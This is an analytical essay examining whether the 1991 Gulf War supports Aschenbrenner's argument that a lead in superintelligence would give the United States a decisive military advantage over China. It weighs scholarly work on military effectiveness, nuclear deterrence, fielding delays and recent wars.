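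But other Iraqi units, about five divisions with some 600 tanks, moved into position across the main American line of advance after the ground attack began. And bombing can't explain why Iraqi engineers didn't know how to dig in a tank. Biddle points out that Iraq's army had fought just as clumsily through most of the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air. Press later went further than Biddle. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a post on the blog Defense Statecraft, summarises a paper in which he argued that the bombing had not seriously weakened the Iraqi army's ability to fight, but it finds his evidence inconclusive.

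Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued instead that the Coalition lost so few soldiers because it understood what was happening on the battlefield and the Iraqis didn't. They called this "situation awareness" and linked it to friction, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's word for everything that makes war harder in practice than on paper. Biddle agrees that both matter but objects that the theory is too vague to test. Mahnken and Watts's own examples give the theory little support, since Iraqi attacks at Khafji and Burqan surprised the Coalition, which still won both battles.

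In his later book, Watts estimates that the gap in friction between the two sides was about as large in 1991 as it was between Germany and the Allies in May 1940. In both campaigns the losing side misjudged where the main attack would come and reacted too slowly to recover. Germany's weapons were not decades ahead of France's, so the comparison counts against the idea that only such a lead can paralyse an army. But Germany's loss rate was more than twenty times the Coalition's. If the gap in friction was similar, something else must have kept the Coalition's losses so low, and its weapons are the obvious candidate.

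Watts also describes what the Coalition failed to do. Much of the Republican Guard escaped, although destroying it was one of the campaign's main aims. By the last days of the war, the Coalition had found fewer than half the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme, because the Iraqis had spent years dispersing and hiding them.

### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1990s many American defence thinkers believed that precision weapons and information technology were transforming warfare, a thesis they called the revolution in military affairs. Mahnken (1995) predicted in *War in the Information Age* that armies would come to win by paralysing and shocking their enemies instead of wearing them down. The Gulf War was the best evidence for this thesis, and Aschenbrenner's account of the war and the conclusion he draws from it are both close to theirs. Biddle noted that if new technology gives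 great power to whoever adopts it first, every country has a strong incentive to adopt it quickly.

Biddle thought the war had instead shown a new ability to punish mistakes. He expected better weapons to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between equally skilled ones. He therefore advised the Pentagon not to cut training to pay for new weapons. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) extends this argument to AI and predicts that human skill will matter even more as armies adopt it.

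Mahnken and Watts objected that Biddle could not rule out a future revolution. Biddle agreed, and had already written in his original article that later weapons might change how battles work. He thought the burden of proof lay with the people predicting the revolution, and that they had misread their main evidence. His research therefore can't refute a claim about weapons that a superintelligence might design, but it makes 1991 a weaker reason for believing such a claim.

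### How much of the first premise survives

Aschenbrenner is right that technology mattered. Biddle argues that the Coalition could not have kept its losses so low with older weapons, however badly the Iraqis fought. Armies as inept as Iraq's had lost before, but the winner's losses had never been so low. Biddle suspected that armies this inept were fairly common, so a country with the best weapons and well-trained troops might well repeat the result.

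But Aschenbrenner's premise is about a lead, and Biddle's reply to Press weakens it more than anything in the original article. Biddle suspects that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. If he is right, the Coalition needed modern weapons and a much more skilled army, but it didn't need to be 20 or 30 years ahead. Aschenbrenner uses that figure to work out how long a lead in superintelligence must be, so his estimate would rest on a gap that existed in 1991 but wasn't needed to win the war.

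Biddle suspected this but didn't test it, since none of the simulation runs gave the Iraqis M1A1s. He also accepted that skill can't make up for every gap in equipment. Press had accused him of implying that another hundred years of Iraqi weapons development would make no difference. Biddle replied that of course it would, because an Iraqi army of 2091 would not suffer the same fate against American troops with 1991 weapons. He thought grossly inferior equipment would be disabling in any era, but he never said how many years behind an army has to be before its skill stops helping.

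## Whether a lead in AI would work the same way against China

A lead of 20 to 30 years may have decided the Gulf War, but Iraq was a far weaker opponent than China would be. Iraqi crews used their Soviet-designed tanks badly, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. China has them, as well as the world's largest manufacturing industry and AI models only months behind the American ones. Its officers have also had 35 years to study how the Coalition won.

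### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear force deters attack if it can survive one and retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent. In Situational Awareness he suggests three ways to do it. Better sensors, with AI to analyse the data, could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unseen and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could then build thousands of interceptors for each missile the rival had left. He adds that a superintelligence might discover something completely new, such as a way to switch off every warhead from a distance.

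The political scientist James Fearon argues against comparing AI with the nuclear revolution, a comparison he attributes to Aschenbrenner among others, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them on the real target, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

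The defender can use fairly simple countermeasures, such as building decoys and disconnecting its command computers from outside networks. Fearon passes on a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, far inland. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a country could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities ahead of time, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

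Fearon also objects that if people may assume AI can do anything physics allows, no defence will ever be good enough. His objection is fair against the idea of switching off warheads remotely, which Aschenbrenner doesn't explain, but weaker against better submarine detection, which navies are already working on.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in an article for *Foreign Affairs* and an interview with 80,000 Hours, though they weren't replying to Aschenbrenner by name. They pointed out that the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are quiet enough to collide by accident. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to mislead anyone listening. On land, the crews of mobile launchers can hide under netting or drive faster.

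An attacker trying to destroy a nuclear arsenal has almost no room for error. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing in 1991, and the Coalition still won easily. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 nuclear warheads, so a country that missed a single submarine could lose many of its cities. A victory with those losses would fail Aschenbrenner's own test of a decisive military advantage, which is winning without significant casualties.

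Some American strategists see value in destroying most of an enemy's arsenal even if some of it survives, because they think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thought this way might threaten war more readily, but a war in which the United States lost two cities would be nothing like the Gulf War.

### The argument from cost

The best reply to Fearon is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) by Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale argues that the expense of stopping missiles has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. If a rival's new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the rival would run out first.

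Pimpale thinks AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the price of aerospace equipment covers desk work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. With costs that low, the leading country could fill orbit with tens of thousands of interceptors and with radar satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

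Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, making products and running launches accounts for 31% to 51% of spending. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make parts and manufacturing much cheaper. The argument also doesn't cover smuggled bombs, which interceptors in orbit can't stop.

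Still, Pimpale is right that decoys and extra missiles cost money, and a defender falling behind in AI may not be able to keep paying for them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly accept that the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt, and that very fast improvement could change their conclusion.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that cites Aschenbrenner's essays, illustrates how little time navies might have. In its scenario, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned *Columbia*-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years more advanced than the navy had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life.

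A rival would notice thousands of new satellites and have some time to respond, but it might not notice if the United States used AI to find mobile launchers in data that American satellites already collect. Winter-Levy thought this hidden progress was more likely to give an attacker a brief opening. Of the advances in Aschenbrenner's case, it would also require building the least new hardware, although it would not solve the problem of submarines.

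According to a commentary from LawAI, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrents survive, and if they don't, countries will take dangerous risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever is winning.

### Getting new weapons into service

The Coalition won with weapons that had already been fielded, meaning built, put into service and given to people trained to use them, rather than with new inventions. Lockheed flew its first stealth test aircraft in 1977, and the US Air Force had the F-117 stealth fighter in service by 1983, eight years before its pilots bombed Baghdad. The Pentagon started the GPS satellite navigation programme in 1973, launched the first satellite in 1978 and still hadn't finished the network when the war began. The US Army began developing the M1 tank in the early 1970s and received the first ones in 1980. The improved M1A1 followed in the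 mid-1980s.

Scharre (2026) writes that American Patriot batteries, which were already in service, almost entirely failed to shoot down the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel. Aschenbrenner uses the war to show what a lead can do, but it also included this failed attempt at missile defence, one of the things he expects superintelligence to perfect.

Several writers doubt that AI will remove this delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society as a whole, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the technology can do. Fearon makes the same point about weapons, arguing that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to set up factories, settle thousands of details and work out how to fight with it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy,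 told Pruet and colleagues that offering AI to a military that can't absorb it is like serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

Recent American experience supports them. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but according to Scharre it produced only hundreds. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also raises doubts about whether the US military can transform itself with AI in the near future. But armed forces can move faster when they have to. After the Defense Secretary made protection against roadside bombs a priority in 2007, the US military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half.

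Aschenbrenner is counting on robot factories to shorten the delay. But people would have to build the first ones with existing industry, and China is much better placed for that than Iraq was. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small drones, and even American-made military drones often contain Chinese parts.

A long delay in fielding new weapons would postpone the leader's advantage and give the rival time to steal the designs, prepare a defence or attack first. It wouldn't cancel the advantage, because the rival would also need time to field its own new weapons.

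Hacking largely avoids the problem. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in all 12 attempts. However, the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Nuclear command systems are hard to break into, and an attacker can't test its malware on them without risking a war. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to fire back if the country has been destroyed, so cutting their communications might not prevent retaliation.

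Conventional forces are more exposed than nuclear ones. Fearon concedes that a country whose AI could shut down an enemy's communications while protecting its own would have a great advantage, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether such a capability is realistic. If it is, a lead in AI could matter a great deal in a war over a limited piece of territory, even if both sides' nuclear weapons still worked.

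### AI as a source of skill

Biddle found that superior weapons kept Coalition losses so low only because the Iraqis made so many mistakes. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so nobody knows whether its troops would make as many today. But Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would supply skill as well as weapons. It could plan the campaign and run the supply lines. Once one drone could fly in formation, engineers could copy its software to all the others.

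Pruet and colleagues describe how better planning might produce a sudden advantage. Some moves look good for the first few steps but turn out badly later. A commander whose AI can plan far enough ahead can set a trap by luring an opponent whose AI can't into making such a move. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a large difference if it was just enough to detect the trap.

The rival would have AI too. Its AI would probably be worse, but Iraq's worst mistakes were elementary, and any officer with a chatbot can now find out how to dig in a tank. In the simulation of 73 Easting, correcting two of those mistakes was enough to make American losses heavy. So a rival's AI might prevent a defeat as one-sided as Iraq's without matching the leader's AI, provided it caught the obvious errors and soldiers acted on its advice. Soldiers don't always do even simple things, though. Iraqi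 lookouts, for example, gave no warning.

The US military used large language models to rank targets and plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Scharre expects China's military to have equally capable models within months. AI may also make deception easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI could work as a "fog of war machine", helping armies hide from each other's sensors.

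So AI could either weaken or strengthen Biddle's objection. It might give the leader the skill that its weapons require, but it might also save China from the incompetence that made Iraq such an easy target. Aschenbrenner's argument requires the first effect to be much larger. That is possible if a superintelligence can find plans that an AI two years older can't understand, but we can't learn from the Gulf War whether such plans exist.

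### What China's military learned from 1991

The Gulf War frightened China's military into modernising. According to The Diplomat, its commanders set out to build a networked force whose services could fight together in what they called "Local Wars Under High-Technology Conditions". The Chinese military's encyclopedia drew lessons about controlling the radio spectrum, attacking from the air, deceiving the enemy and keeping advanced weapons supplied. It also recommended fortifications and minefields. The Diplomat criticises Chinese officers for paying too little attention to the skill of ordinary soldiers because they had accepted the American idea of a revolution in military affairs.

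So China may still have a weakness, though a different one from the one Aschenbrenner describes. In 1990 Iraq gave the Coalition more than five months to assemble its forces. China has built missiles that could hit American bases in the western Pacific, and Fearon already considers this a big problem for the United States. China could use them to try to stop a similar build-up before it was complete.

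Fearon also expects AI to help the defender in a conventional war, once both sides have it. Troops have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and more accurate weapons make that more dangerous. This would help the United States defend Taiwan, but it would make an invasion of China even harder.

### Wars with limited aims

The Coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait in 1991. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, until the United States invaded Iraq and took Baghdad in three weeks. The United States also had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991 and didn't use any of them. So even Aschenbrenner's example was a limited war in which the stronger side used part of its power to achieve part of what it might have wanted.

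In most wars, governments commit only as much as they think the goal is worth, so a weaker opponent can win by caring more. The United States, for example, spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and then left. Determination matters even more between nuclear powers. Fearon compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A Chinese government fighting for its survival would accept a very high risk.

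Aschenbrenner has two good replies. He is writing about a contest over who controls the future, in which neither side would hold much back. Superintelligence might also make determination matter less, because a president who could send robots instead of soldiers would face less opposition at home. Experts who spoke to Pruet and colleagues worried about this, which they called "riskless warfare". Robots would remove the risk to the attacker's soldiers, but its cities would still be at risk as long as the other side could fire nuclear missiles.

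### What later wars have shown

Aschenbrenner's more recent example of a decisive lead is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of what he describes as 300 missiles. That was an impressive defence against conventional explosives, but the remaining 1% is three missiles, which would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads. Winter-Levy also points out that a country the size of the United States is far harder to defend than a small one.

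Missile defence did less well in the next two wars with Iran. In June 2025 Israeli aircraft gained control of the air over much of Iran within days, but Iranian missiles still killed more than two dozen people in Israel. In Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Scharre describes the longer war that began on 28 February 2026. American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days and lost seven service members. But Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. In June 2026 its government was still in power and still had tight control of the Strait of Hormuz.

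Judged by casualties alone, the United States came close to repeating the Gulf War. But it couldn't stop Iran from firing back, and its defence was expensive. Shooting down an Iranian Shahed drone, which costs about $35,000, with a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, over 100 times the price of the drone. The United States used up roughly half its Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran.

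Pimpale expects AI to solve this problem, and engineers have already made some progress. The Merops, a new American interceptor, costs about $15,000, but it is meant for drones, and ballistic missiles are much harder to stop.

The war in Ukraine is a weaker test of Aschenbrenner's claim, because neither side is decades ahead. Foreign Affairs reports that neither has won control of the air, and that since mid-2023 both have had to attack with small groups of infantry. The technology gap in Ukraine is more typical than the one in the Gulf War. Scharre cites another study by Biddle, of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the average gap in military technology was less than three years. Like most wars, the one in Ukraine can't show what a 20-year lead would do, which is one reason the Gulf War has been so important in this debate.

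One Ukrainian operation did involve nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled cheap drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy strategic bombers at their airfields. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Russia had long said it might answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, and that this didn't stop Ukraine. Aschenbrenner could reasonably call the raid an early version of the attack he describes with mouse-sized drones. But the raid didn't damage Russia's missile submarines, and Fearon uses it to support the opposite view, as a sign that a country facing perfect missile defence could still smuggle a nuclear weapon past it.
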